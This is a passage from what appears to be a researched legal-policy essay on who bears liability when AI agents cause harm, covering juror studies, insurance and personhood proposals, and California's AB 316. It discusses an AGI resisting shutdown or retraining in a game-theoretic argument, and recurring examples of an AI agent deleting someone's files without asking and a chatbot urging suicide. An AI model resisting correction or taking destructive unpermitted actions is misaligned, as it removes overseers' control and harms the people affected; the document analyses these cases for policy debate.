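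Bigman and colleagues' explanation is hard to reconcile with moral outsourcing. It implies that a company benefits when its AI appears to have no motives, whereas Chowdhury fears that the company benefits when the AI appears to have some. One of their studies tested this by telling 737 people either that the algorithm was a tool or that it was "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions of its own. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60, but average outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people condemned the humanlike algorithm more but also forgave it more, and that the two effects cancelled out.

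Information about the people behind the algorithm had a much clearer effect. In another study, outrage averaged 5.8 out of 7 when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, about the same as for a human recruiter, and 5.0 when it came from a company known for treating them well. So a journalist who wants readers to react to a biased algorithm as they would to a biased manager might do better to report on who built it than to argue about whether to call it an agent.

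Studies disagree about how people judge an algorithm's motives. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found in four studies with 1,252 participants that people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. Bigman also worked on the project with the conflicting result, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from a rivalry between research groups. It suggests that people have no settled view of what goes on inside an algorithm, and that details of the story can shift their judgment in either direction.

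### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

A jury cannot order an AI system to pay, so any blame jurors would give it has to be assigned to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives that blame in an experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three.

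Of the 190 people whose answers passed the researchers' checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. They did so most often where the company had also contributed to the harm. In one of those accidents, which resembled the architect's, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server without asking. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault and did not want the company blamed separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

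Three participants first divided the blame for a leaked manuscript identically, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers differed widely. The table also shows what each answer would mean for a $100,000 loss if the law reduces the victim's damages by her own share of the fault and makes each defendant pay only for its share.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Victim can claim in total | Company owes |
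|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Victim and user take more, company less | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

If the user has no money, the victim collects only the amount in the last column. As far as anyone can tell, the third juror did not mean to excuse the company, but the victim could receive up to $25,000 less under that juror's decision than under the first juror's.

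In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI (73%), the company did not take on the AI's whole share of the blame. That is alarming only to someone who thinks a company should answer for everything its AI does. By a stricter measure, the company ended up with less than its proportional share, as in the table's last row, in 26 of the 95 cases where the researchers could calculate this (27%). No comparison group repeated the task with the AI still available to blame, so some of the shift in blame may simply have been second thoughts.

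Elish's crumple zone fits many of these answers, because the AI's blame most often went to the user. But the victim gained blame in 40 of the 71 cases, sometimes along with the user, and neither Elish's idea nor Chowdhury's predicts that.

Unlike Joo, Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between seeing a mind in the AI and blaming it. But their questions about mind concerned the AI systems participants used in daily life, not the one in the story. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as just a program may still blame a fictional agent that deletes files.

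### Juries, regulators and settlements

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and judge alone. Participants have to accept the facts as the researcher states them, such as Carro and Lagnado's statement that an AI system chose to hack a bank. In a trial, the victim's lawyers would dispute that description and produce the company's test results and emails. Bigman and colleagues' study of the algorithm's makers suggests that such evidence could outweigh the effect of a humanlike name. Jurors also hear a judge's instructions and must argue with one another before they reach a verdict.

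Real jurors may bring other attitudes to a case against a company. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. The higher standard would limit what a company gains by blaming its AI, while the suspicion might help explain why some of the AI's blame ended up with victims.

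None of these experiments studied regulators, who work from statutes and can demand documents before deciding whom to pursue. California sued OpenAI less than four months after the "rogue" headlines, so that language did not stop every authority from acting. It might still have affected how many voters wanted the state to act or how quickly the state acted, but a vignette experiment cannot measure either effect.

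Settlements are even harder to study. A company decides what to offer by estimating what a jury would award, what a trial would cost and how much bad publicity it would bring. If lawyers on both sides expected jurors to blame the company slightly less on average, the offer could fall even if no jury heard the case. But companies often settle on confidential terms, as Character Technologies did with Megan Garcia, so researchers cannot check whether the amounts victims received varied with how companies had described their AI.

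## The case that personhood would strengthen accountability

Juries cannot order an AI system to pay damages today. Some supporters of AI personhood would let the system owe debts and ensure it could pay them. A victim would then have one obvious defendant and would not need to find out which of several companies made the mistake.

### One defendant with money

The architect's case is harder if several companies built the freight company's agent. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that an agent may combine one company's base model, another's fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and a third's data. Each company can blame the others, and the freight company can blame all three. The architect might need confidential records from all of them before she knew whom to sue.

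Now suppose that the agent is a registered legal person with a compulsory insurance policy for $1 million. The architect looks up the agent, sues it, and proves that it wrongly deleted her drawings. The insurer pays her $400,000 and then tries to recover the money from whichever company was at fault. It makes sense for the insurer to trace the fault, because it has more money and experience for such disputes than an architect does.

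This works only if the companies remain liable. If the law released them when it created the AI person, the insurer would have nobody to recover its losses from. The insurer would charge higher premiums, and a careless developer would have less reason to improve.

### Who would fund the AI person

Insurance for an AI person is an old idea. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit. In Solum's story, a program helps a human trustee choose investments and pay the beneficiaries. It does this so well that people setting up trusts begin to require the trustee to follow its advice, and eventually one of them sets up a trust without a human trustee.

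A trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, but a program acting as trustee owns nothing to repay it with. Solum replied that the program could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. The premium would presumably come out of the trust. Solum also noted that the manufacturer might already be responsible for a malfunction under product liability law, and did not propose to change that.

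Solum saw that insurance has limits. Insurers may refuse to cover intentional wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program that steals. He argued that a program built to run a simple trust could not steal, so it needed no deterrent. He conceded in a footnote that a more capable system might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information from other AI systems. Today's agents are more like that system than the simple trust program.

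Alicia Lai, then a law student, presented personhood as a reform of compensation law in The Regulatory Review's *Encouraging Efficient Errors in AI Technologies*. Lai objects to strict liability because it penalises errors that a system needs to make to learn. Lai also thinks negligence is too hard on victims, because they can usually show that the AI caused the harm but not which human was behind it. Lai would make each AI system a limited liability company that victims could sue directly and that had to carry insurance. The company's human members and managers would have limited liability unless they acted badly enough for a court to pierce the corporate veil.

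Lai's plan makes a case easier to prove, but it deliberately relieves manufacturers of most of the risk. If the insurance policy is too small to cover the harm, the victim bears the rest, as with any underfunded entity.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes dividing the roles between two companies. An AI system would run an operating company, which would sign contracts and hold assets. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company and could veto its decisions or shut it down. Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, is developing a pilot in Cyprus. The operating company would keep secure logs of its important decisions, publish quarterly reports and undergo annual audits, all of which could help a victim prove a claim.

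The money is less secure, because half of the operating company's net profit would go to research, legal work and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. If the company made a net profit of €200,000 a year, it would have kept at most €200,000 after two years, so a judgment for €400,000 could leave half the debt unpaid.

Brensing says the holding company bears "ultimate legal liability", but elsewhere says that victims would reach it by piercing the corporate veil, which is a very different promise. Those victims would face the same obstacle as the asbestos claimants in *Adams v Cape Industries*. A written guarantee from the holding company would remove that obstacle.

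Leibo and colleagues propose a modern version of the Roman fund that limited a master's liability for a slave's business. Their "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance to cover damage done by an agent. Depending on how a legislature wrote the rule, the fund could guarantee victims a minimum payment or cap what the owner owes. The researchers, who work at a company that supplies base models, do not settle the liability of such companies. They make the large assumption that other rules already make those companies behave as they should.

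Former federal judge Katherine Forrest's argument about liability weighs against the view that AI personhood would strengthen accountability. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024) would trace harm back to human beings even if an AI system were sentient and meant to cause it. She reasons that the harm is foreseeable because the people who build such systems know they can act autonomously.

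Forrest suggests a pool of money for harm caused by software that has spread across so many computers that nobody can find its source. Everyone who deployed AI publicly would have to register it and buy insurance similar to no-fault cover. Forrest warns that the pool could encourage recklessness, because others would share the cost, and that it could run out.

| Proposal | Source of compensation | Whether the developer stays liable |
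|---|---|---|
| Solum | Insurance bought by the AI trustee | Yes, for a defective product |
| Lai, in The Regulatory Review | The AI's own company and its compulsory insurance | Mostly not, except for egregious wrongs |
| Brensing | The operating company's assets and earnings | Not settled; the holding company pays if a court pierces the veil |
| Leibo and colleagues | Registered capital or insurance | Not settled |
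| Forrest | The responsible humans, or an insurance pool; no AI defendant | Yes, if the harm can be traced to it |

### The same protection without a new person

A legislature could require insurance for AI agents without making them legal persons, just as it can require car insurance without making cars legal persons. It could make whoever deploys an agent register it, insure it and pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless. Anyone harmed could then use the register to find out who deployed the agent.

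The two approaches differ when the loss is larger than the policy. Suppose the compulsory policy covers $1 million, the freight company has $5 million of its own, and the architect can prove that the agent wrongly deleted her files.

| Rule | She recovers on a $400,000 loss | She recovers on a $3 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a person and the company is released | $400,000 | $1 million |
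| The agent is a person and the company is liable if careless | $400,000 | $3 million if she proves carelessness, otherwise $1 million |
| No AI person; the company is liable without fault | $400,000 | $3 million |

Personhood makes no difference to the injured person when the insurance policy covers her loss. A legislature could combine personhood with strict liability for the company, and she would then recover the full $3 million, but only because of the strict liability.

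Courts could also make fault easier to prove without imposing strict liability. Product liability already has a malfunction doctrine, which can let a victim rely on the way a product failed instead of identifying the exact defect. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar doctrine for negligence, and would also allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Both changes might help the architect, who may not know which setting failed and whose loss a court might class as purely financial. She would still have to persuade the court that deleting a stranger's only copies was serious enough to qualify.

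Strict liability also has critics. In an abstract published by LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld says many scholars favour it because victims will rarely be able to prove carelessness or a defect in an opaque AI system. Geistfeld argues that the theory they rely on biases the comparison towards strict liability. But some doubts about insuring AI, such as the danger that thousands of agents share the same defect, apply whoever holds the policy.

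### Agents without owners

Insurance rules for deployers do not help if there is no deployer. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They expect such cases to become common, because owners will die, hide behind shell companies or run agents through networks that nobody controls. A law requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would fail in these cases.

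Leibo and colleagues base their proposal on how maritime law treats ships. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or impossible to identify, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If nobody comes forward to pay, the court can sell it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

Maritime law offers a good way to seize an agent's money, but it does not show that the agent should be a person. Alexander and colleagues explain that a claim against a thing (a claim *in rem*) gives a court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the court did not hold the casks responsible for anything. A legislature could let courts seize an ownerless agent's digital wallet on the same basis.

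With either method, the victim recovers only what is in the wallet. An agent could also copy itself and get new credentials after a court punished it. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which takes over a failed company's business without its debts. They suggest permanent identifiers, records of which agent created which, and probation for new agents from an operator with a bad record.

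Enforcement would depend heavily on the few companies that run the base models. They would check an agent's credentials and refuse to serve one that had lost its registration. These companies are easy to find and usually have money. If an ownerless agent needs their services to operate, a legislature could require them to contribute to a compensation fund, so victims would not have to rely on the agent's savings.

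### Rights that might make people safer

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend AI rights as a way to prevent violence between humans and AI systems. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems at least as capable as humans that can carry out long-term plans. It does not assume that these systems are conscious.

A company that discovers that its AGI's goals differ somewhat from its own will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AGI can foresee this and has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that each side would then do best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are invented; the first number in each cell is for humans and the second for the AGI.

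| | AGI keeps the peace | AGI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AGI does, humans get one more point by attacking than by not attacking, and the same is true for the AGI. Both therefore attack, and each side gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein would let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wronged them. Humans might then trade computing power for a cure for a disease. Courts can enforce many small bargains, but no court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. They argue that a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and it would benefit AIs largely at humans' expense.

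If future trade raises the payoff from mutual peace from 3 to 10, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner, which yields only 4. Attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so in this example trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are not a complete solution. Their argument also requires humans to have something worth selling, which Salib and Goldstein think may remain true even if AGIs become better at every task. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) makes a related case for giving "quasi-rights" to systems that can threaten or bargain, as long as nobody has a credible way to control them.

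For accident victims, the right to own property matters most. The threat of damages would do little to deter a system that owns nothing and already expects its maker to switch it off. If the system had savings, it could lose them, and a victim could collect damages from them. But the right to bring tort claims lets an AGI sue others for harming it. Salib and Goldstein treat imposing legal duties on the AGI as a further step that these rights would make possible. If a legislature granted only the rights, an AGI could sue the architect for damaging its property, while she might still have no claim against it for deleting her drawings.

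Developers would also gain an argument against liability. An AGI that could contract with any willing customer, even against its developer's wishes, would be partly outside the developer's control, so the developer would argue that it should not have to pay for harm it could not stop. Salib and Goldstein welcome laws that hold people accountable for misusing AI, but think such laws will fail once systems can operate without human oversight. A statute granting AI rights could still preserve the developer's liability for building and releasing the system.

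Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks rights would have the opposite effect on safety. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that humans may find it impossible to control a system that believes it may be conscious and has rights of its own. Salib and Goldstein might reply that a system with no rights also has reasons to resist control. Neither side has evidence from an actual AGI, and the effect of rights may depend on how developers train the system.

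### Protecting AI systems for their own sake

Other people want legal protection for AI systems because the systems themselves might matter morally. Suleyman cites "Could AI Be Conscious?", a *Guardian* essay of 19 July 2026 by the philosopher William MacAskill and Lucius Caviola, as part of a growing movement that holds this view. The movement's supporters argue that AI systems may be conscious now or soon, and may deserve protections similar to those of other conscious beings. Suleyman denies that AI systems feel anything.

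A company could profit if courts accepted that its AI system had interests of its own, which is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company. The claim could still be true, just as a drug may work even though its manufacturer wants to sell it. Sebo's *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* uses moral uncertainty to argue for legal personhood for both insects and AI systems. Making ants legal persons would not help a company escape a lawsuit, so attacking corporate motives does not answer Sebo's argument.

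Animal-welfare law shows how to protect a being without shifting liability onto it. A cruelty statute forbids people to mistreat a dog in certain ways, and a public official can prosecute those who do. The dog owns nothing and cannot be a defendant. If it bites a postman, his claim is against its owner, and in some places he doesn't have to prove carelessness.

A law for AI systems could follow the same design, as Kurki's imagined Robot Welfare Act does for household robots. It could forbid particular kinds of mistreatment, leave enforcement to an official rather than the developer, and state that it does not change anyone's liability or a court's power to obtain evidence. Companies can also set such rules themselves. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) reports that Anthropic has banned abusive behaviour towards its models. Such a rule restricts users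 but does not determine who pays when a model deletes someone's files.

### Fictional persons and legal identity

The accountability proposals and the moral arguments call for different kinds of legal person. Alexander and colleagues distinguish the fictional legal personhood of companies from the legal identity of human beings. The law creates fictional persons to organise liability among people, and can abolish them. It recognises, rather than creates, a person with a legal identity, whose rights rest on facts about what that person is. Under international law and in most countries, legal identity brings rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

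Alexander and colleagues regard the two categories as mutually exclusive. They argue that even a river with legal personality belongs in the same category as companies, because the legal person is really an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river.

Solum's insured trustee, Lai's company and Brensing's operating company need personhood only as a legal fiction. If one of them left victims unpaid, a legislature could demand more capital or abolish that kind of entity, but it could not abolish an AI system whose legal identity it had recognised.

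Legal identity would also give a developer a new excuse. Parents do not normally pay for harm done by their adult children, however badly they raised them, and a developer could ask for the same treatment. But the system's freedom from slavery would presumably stop the developer from owning or selling it, so a company that wanted only a shield from liability would do better with a fictional person.

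Hoel and Aguirre object that even a conscious AI system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for human-like personhood. They think this problem is getting worse because frontier systems increasingly resemble swarms. If thousands of copies share a memory and a task, a court would have to decide how many persons there were before it could recognise any of them.

Leibo and colleagues largely reject the distinction between fictional and natural persons, because they think communities confer every kind of personhood. They would give an ownerless trading agent duties like those of a ship. They would consider giving protections like those of a river to a "generative ghost", an AI system trained on a dead relative's diaries and messages, if the family came to see it as an ancestor. This flexibility would let a legislature choose only the rights and duties it needed. It would also make it harder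 to argue that an AI system with duties belongs to a category that can never have human-like rights.

### Whether protection and liability would stay separate

Animal law gives some reason to think that a legislature could protect AI systems without changing who pays for the harm they do. Britain outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, and no modern cruelty statute makes animals liable for damages. Courts have also resisted recognising animals as persons. According to the Institute for Family Studies, lawyers for an animal welfare organisation asked New York courts to recognise two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, as persons and free them from unlawful detention. An appeal court refused, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions.

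That reasoning would be less effective against an AI system, because an agent with a registered name and an insurance policy could bear a legal duty and pay for breaking it. A statute that gave AI systems legal duties solely to help victims could therefore remove one reason for denying those systems rights.

AI systems also differ from animals in that companies can design a system to appeal to people, and even to ask for its freedom. Leibo and colleagues note that developers decide how humanlike a system seems and have commercial reasons to encourage attachment. Users who love a companion system may then demand legal protection for it, so Leibo and colleagues would tie any protection to rules against manipulating users.

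Some advocates want more than protection for AI systems. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that systems with the intelligence and agency of human adults should have legal rights to act independently, because people who only receive protection cannot pursue their own interests. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sees problems with every compromise. Partial rights would still oppress AI systems that deserved full equality, yet even partial protection could hinder people who needed to test, confine or shut off a dangerous system. Lawmakers who adopted an animal-welfare model would have to exempt safety work explicitly and defend the exemption against people who sincerely regarded it as cruel.

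Naaman and Pasquale doubt that science will ever settle whether AI systems are conscious. They write that researchers can measure what an AI system does, but people will always have to judge whether the results amount to consciousness. Forrest would resolve such doubts in the AI system's favour. That may be reasonable for a ban on gratuitous cruelty, which places little burden on other people. It is much harder to justify for a right that would leave the architect unpaid, because nobody doubts that she has interests.

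Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale reject robot rights altogether in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024). They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights, and that debate about robot rights distracts from the harm machines do to people, especially marginalised people. They consider corporate rights the best legal analogy, and fear that robot rights would also increase the power of capital and protect companies from accountability. The history of American corporations supports part of this fear, since their rights grew faster than their owners' liabilities. The objection is weaker against proposals to give an AI entity duties and insurance but no constitutional rights, provided the companies behind it remain liable.

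Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern on 30 October 2026, when he warned AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. He also wanted humans to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Catholic World News reported the speech in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026).

Innocent IV could at least excommunicate the guilty members of a corporate body, but an AI entity might have no human members. A law that created such an entity would therefore have to name the people and companies that remained responsible for its actions.

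## Rules that keep developers and deployers answerable

Lawmakers can decide who is responsible for harm caused by an AI system without deciding whether the system could ever be a person. California did this in October 2025 with a law that bars defendants from using one particular defense. Other states have declared that AI systems are not persons. Neither kind of law ensures that victims are compensated, so victims also need rules about who must be able to pay damages, and evidence that shows what went wrong.

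### California's ban on the autonomy defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its one operative rule is that a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". If the architect sued in California, the rule would bind the freight company, the developer and any firm that had fine-tuned the model. It applies to civil lawsuits, not prosecutions.

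The technology industry at first opposed the bill outright. The lobby groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet called it premature and a threat to innovation, and TechNet warned that it might make companies strictly liable for any harm connected with AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in May 2025 that the bill did not change the grounds for liability and removed only a "theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California. The committee added that opponents had not explained why letting a company blame its software would be good policy.

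By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a narrower and better objection. They told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that they understood the bill's purpose, but that judges might read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. Amendments in September 2025 addressed this almost word for word. A defendant may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, show that someone else was at fault, and raise any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason not to pay even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. According to *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, the amendments ended the opposition and the legislature approved the bill unanimously.

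The amendments also allow a defendant with evidence to argue that an AI system acted unforeseeably. In May the Assembly committee had quoted an earlier analysis that predicted this argument and called it "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". A victim's lawyer who quotes the committee's May analysis to a judge will be relying on the aims of a bill that the legislature later changed.

In the architect's case, the freight company could no longer rely solely on the defense that the agent deleted the drawings by itself, though it would still have plenty of other arguments.

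| Freight company's argument | Whether AB 316 allows it |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete the drawings, so the company did not cause the loss | No |
| The agent had done 50,000 clean-ups without touching anyone else's files, so nobody had reason to expect this | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The drive failed the next day and would have destroyed the drawings anyway | Yes, as evidence on causation |
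| The developer's latest update removed a confirmation step | Yes, as evidence of another's fault |
| The architect kept no copies | Yes, as evidence of another's fault |
| The company was careless, but the agent's decision broke the chain of causation | Unclear |

The amendments protect arguments about causation, and the last argument is one of these, but it depends entirely on the agent's autonomy. If a court accepted it, AB 316 would forbid almost nothing, so courts should probably reject it.

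If a jury put 50% of the fault on the freight company, 30% on the developer and 20% on the architect herself, her $400,000 claim would shrink to $320,000. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, so she could collect all $320,000 from the freight company, which would have to pursue the developer for its $120,000. The jury could not assign any fault to the agent, because AB 316 preserves only evidence about the fault of another "person or entity". But a company managed by an agent is an entity. If the freight company had put the agent in charge of a separate LLC, it could blame the LLC without mentioning the software's autonomy.

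For now AB 316 changes little, since no defendant is known to have won with the argument it forbids. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, conceded that it does not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. The Children's Advocacy Institute hoped it would save time by preventing companies from filing motions and appeals on the point, so that they would settle earlier. That is plausible, but defendants can present much of the same evidence when arguing about foreseeability, and lawyers will fight over that too. The rule would matter more if another state began to recognise AI entities, because defendants would then have a more credible party to blame than a chatbot.

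The Children's Advocacy Institute also told the governor that the law was urgent because some developers had claimed something like free-speech rights for AI. Its letter describes a Glimpse AI chatbot that urged a user to commit suicide. When a researcher complained, the company declined to act and called moderation "censorship" of the AI's "language and thoughts". AB 316 does not restrict such claims. Free speech counts as another affirmative defence, and OpenAI has already pleaded it in the California lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide.

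### State bans on AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American ban on AI personhood in 2022. Its statute, which Mukherjee and Chang quote, provides that artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list of exclusions that includes land, weather, plants and atmospheric gases.

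Sital Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, read the legislative records of Idaho and Utah and questioned some of the legislators for *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. The legislators mostly thought a person was a genetic human being. An Idaho representative, Tammy Nichols, had said she did not want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences". She later also mentioned individual accountability, but the debates were mainly about human dignity, not who pays when an AI system harms someone.

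Corporations have no genes, so both states had to exempt them. Idaho's exemption covers corporations and other legal entities that its law recognised before 1 July 2022. The date probably applies to kinds of entity, since otherwise every company formed after it would lose its personhood. An LLC run by software therefore keeps its personhood, but a Delaware AIC might not qualify for the exemption because it would be a new kind of entity. If an Idaho judge refused to treat the AIC as a person, people it harmed might be unable to sue it, but its owner might also lose protection from liability.

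The bans do not block free-speech defences either, because the companies that Stanger and Schneier criticise did not need their chatbots to be persons to raise them. State legislatures also cannot narrow the federal constitution's protection of free speech.

As introduced in September 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would have declared AI systems non-sentient and barred them from owning property or marrying. Unlike the older bans, it would also have barred them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. That would stop an Ohio company from formally appointing an AI agent as its manager, but the company could still appoint a human who approved whatever the agent proposed. A Delaware company could also argue that Delaware law decides who manages it. The bill will lapse unless it passes both chambers before Ohio's legislative session closes on 31 December 2026.

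Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, call such proposals "exclusion bills". They approach moral status through the philosopher John Rawls, who tied political personhood to two abilities: a sense of justice and a conception of what makes a life good. On that view, a genetic test uses the wrong criterion, because it would exclude an AI system whatever its abilities. Most voters seem to agree with the legislators. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The poll is better evidence of voters' views on AI rights than on liability, which is a separate matter.

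Kalantry reaches the legislators' conclusion by applying a test from the law professor Jessica Berg, under which a non-human entity may become a legal person if it has morally relevant interests of its own or if its personhood would benefit people and society. Corporations pass because they let people pool money and give victims someone to sue. Kalantry thinks today's AI systems fail because they have no morally relevant interests and because personhood could leave victims suing an AI system with few assets instead of its developer. She also doubts that developers need this protection, since they are already raising enormous sums and releasing products quickly without it.

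A ban drafted for Kalantry's reason would differ from Idaho's. It might provide that no developer or deployer is less liable because an AI system, or a company run by one, is also liable. That would cover AI-run LLCs, which present bans do not.

Hoel and Aguirre would change the systems themselves by having developers use "qualiaphobic" neural networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would remove the main moral reason for giving an AI system rights. But scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, so a developer could follow the advice and still face people who believed that its system suffered.

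### Rules on who must be able to pay

AB 316 and the personhood bans both leave a victim with a human or corporate defendant, but that defendant may be nearly bankrupt. Zucca, whose model of AI entities predicts this problem, would accept limited liability for them on three conditions, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. First, the law would combine liability across entities under common control. Second, developers would be liable for harm from defects in their models and would hold capital to pay for it. Third, regulators would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent. Each condition has a cost, which the earlier drone company example can help estimate.

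The fleet's owner had divided it among ten entities holding $500,000 each. If the law combines their liability, a crash by any one of them exposes the whole $5 million. Safety testing then saves the owner an average of $200,000 a year instead of $20,000, which is just enough to cover the cost of the testing. Victims of a $10 million crash would still be $5 million short, because they could not reach the owner's other assets.

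The cost of adding up liability falls first on people who lend to one of the entities. If a fleet has a 5% chance of a serious crash each year, spread evenly over the ten entities, a lender to one of them faces a 0.5% chance that a crash will ruin its borrower when each entity is liable only for its own crashes. With liability added up, a crash anywhere in the group could ruin the borrower, so the risk rises to 5% and the lender will charge more interest. Because testing would cut that risk to 1%, the lender gains a reason to ask whether the owner tests its drones, so at least some of the extra cost goes toward making the fleet safer.

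Owners would try to avoid the rule by hiding their control. Ten friends could each own one company on paper and pass the profits to the real owner as licence fees. A statute would have to define control by who receives the money and who can change the software, as well as who holds the shares. Ten truly independent firms would still escape the rule, even if they all ran the same defective model.

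Only developer liability deals with that case. In the earlier example, a shared defect left victims with $95 million of unpaid losses. A developer could set aside that much in advance, but if its investors expect a 10% return and safe assets earn 4%, holding the money would cost $5.7 million a year. That is more than the average harm it would cover, which is less than $5 million a year even at a 5% annual chance of failure. Insurance might be cheaper, because an insurer that also covers storms and fires can back many unrelated risks with the same capital.

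These figures are invented, and the burden would vary widely among developers. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars already has the assets, so the capital rule would matter far less to it than the liability rule. The capital rule would matter more to a start-up, which has fewer assets. A university group may be unable to release a free model if it must hold capital against everything strangers do with it. A legislature could exempt small developers, but their models can still cause large losses. It could also tie the required capital to how widely businesses use a model, but the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know that.

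Developers resist liability as well as capital requirements. In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis (2026) criticizes developers for denying that state product liability laws apply to their models. Tsalidis wants the most powerful AI systems held to the same rules as cars, medicines and power tools. Even under those rules, a victim must show that the model was defective, and the developer will often blame the deployer for setting it up badly.

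Zucca's condition about incentives is the hardest to apply. In the example of a defect with a 0.4% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm, a solvency rule gave the developer no reward for cutting that chance to 0.1%. A regulator could fix this by charging the developer the average yearly harm, which would be $400,000 without the safety work and $100,000 with it. The developer would then save $300,000 a year, the same as the average harm it had prevented. But a 0.4% chance means one failure in 250 years on average, and a 0.1% chance means one in 1,000, so no regulator could tell them apart by waiting for accidents. It would have to judge the quality of the developer's tests, and a developer with a lot of money at stake would dispute the assumptions behind that judgment.

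Compulsory insurance could help to meet the three conditions, though it is not one of them. It makes an insurer judge the deployer's precautions, and the insurer loses money if it judges badly. A mandate would need two details that lawmakers can easily forget. The insurer should have to pay the victim even if the deployer broke the terms of the policy. The minimum cover should also apply to each accident rather than to a whole year, because otherwise one victim's claim may use up the cover before a second victim is paid.

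A legislature can extend vicarious liability to AI agents without treating them as persons, by providing that an agent's acts count as the deployer's own. Courts would then have to decide what counts as a mistake. If they compare the agent with a careful human clerk, a freight company whose agent deleted a stranger's files would be liable, because a clerk would have asked first. Comparing the agent with the best software on the market could make a small business using last year's model liable for an error that no human would have avoided.

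The main drawback of such a rule is that it makes the deployer liable even when the fault began with the developer. Large companies can negotiate over who bears that liability, but a freight company that accepted standard terms of service may find that the developer's liability to it is capped at a year's subscription fees. Lawmakers who make deployers answer for agents would therefore need to restrict such caps, or small businesses would end up paying for developers' mistakes.

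### Registers, named humans and readable records

None of these rules helps a victim who cannot find the deployer or prove what the agent did. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that humans keep control of AI systems, that AI systems be registered, and that people be able to read an AI system's decisions in court, so that it cannot be used to avoid liability.

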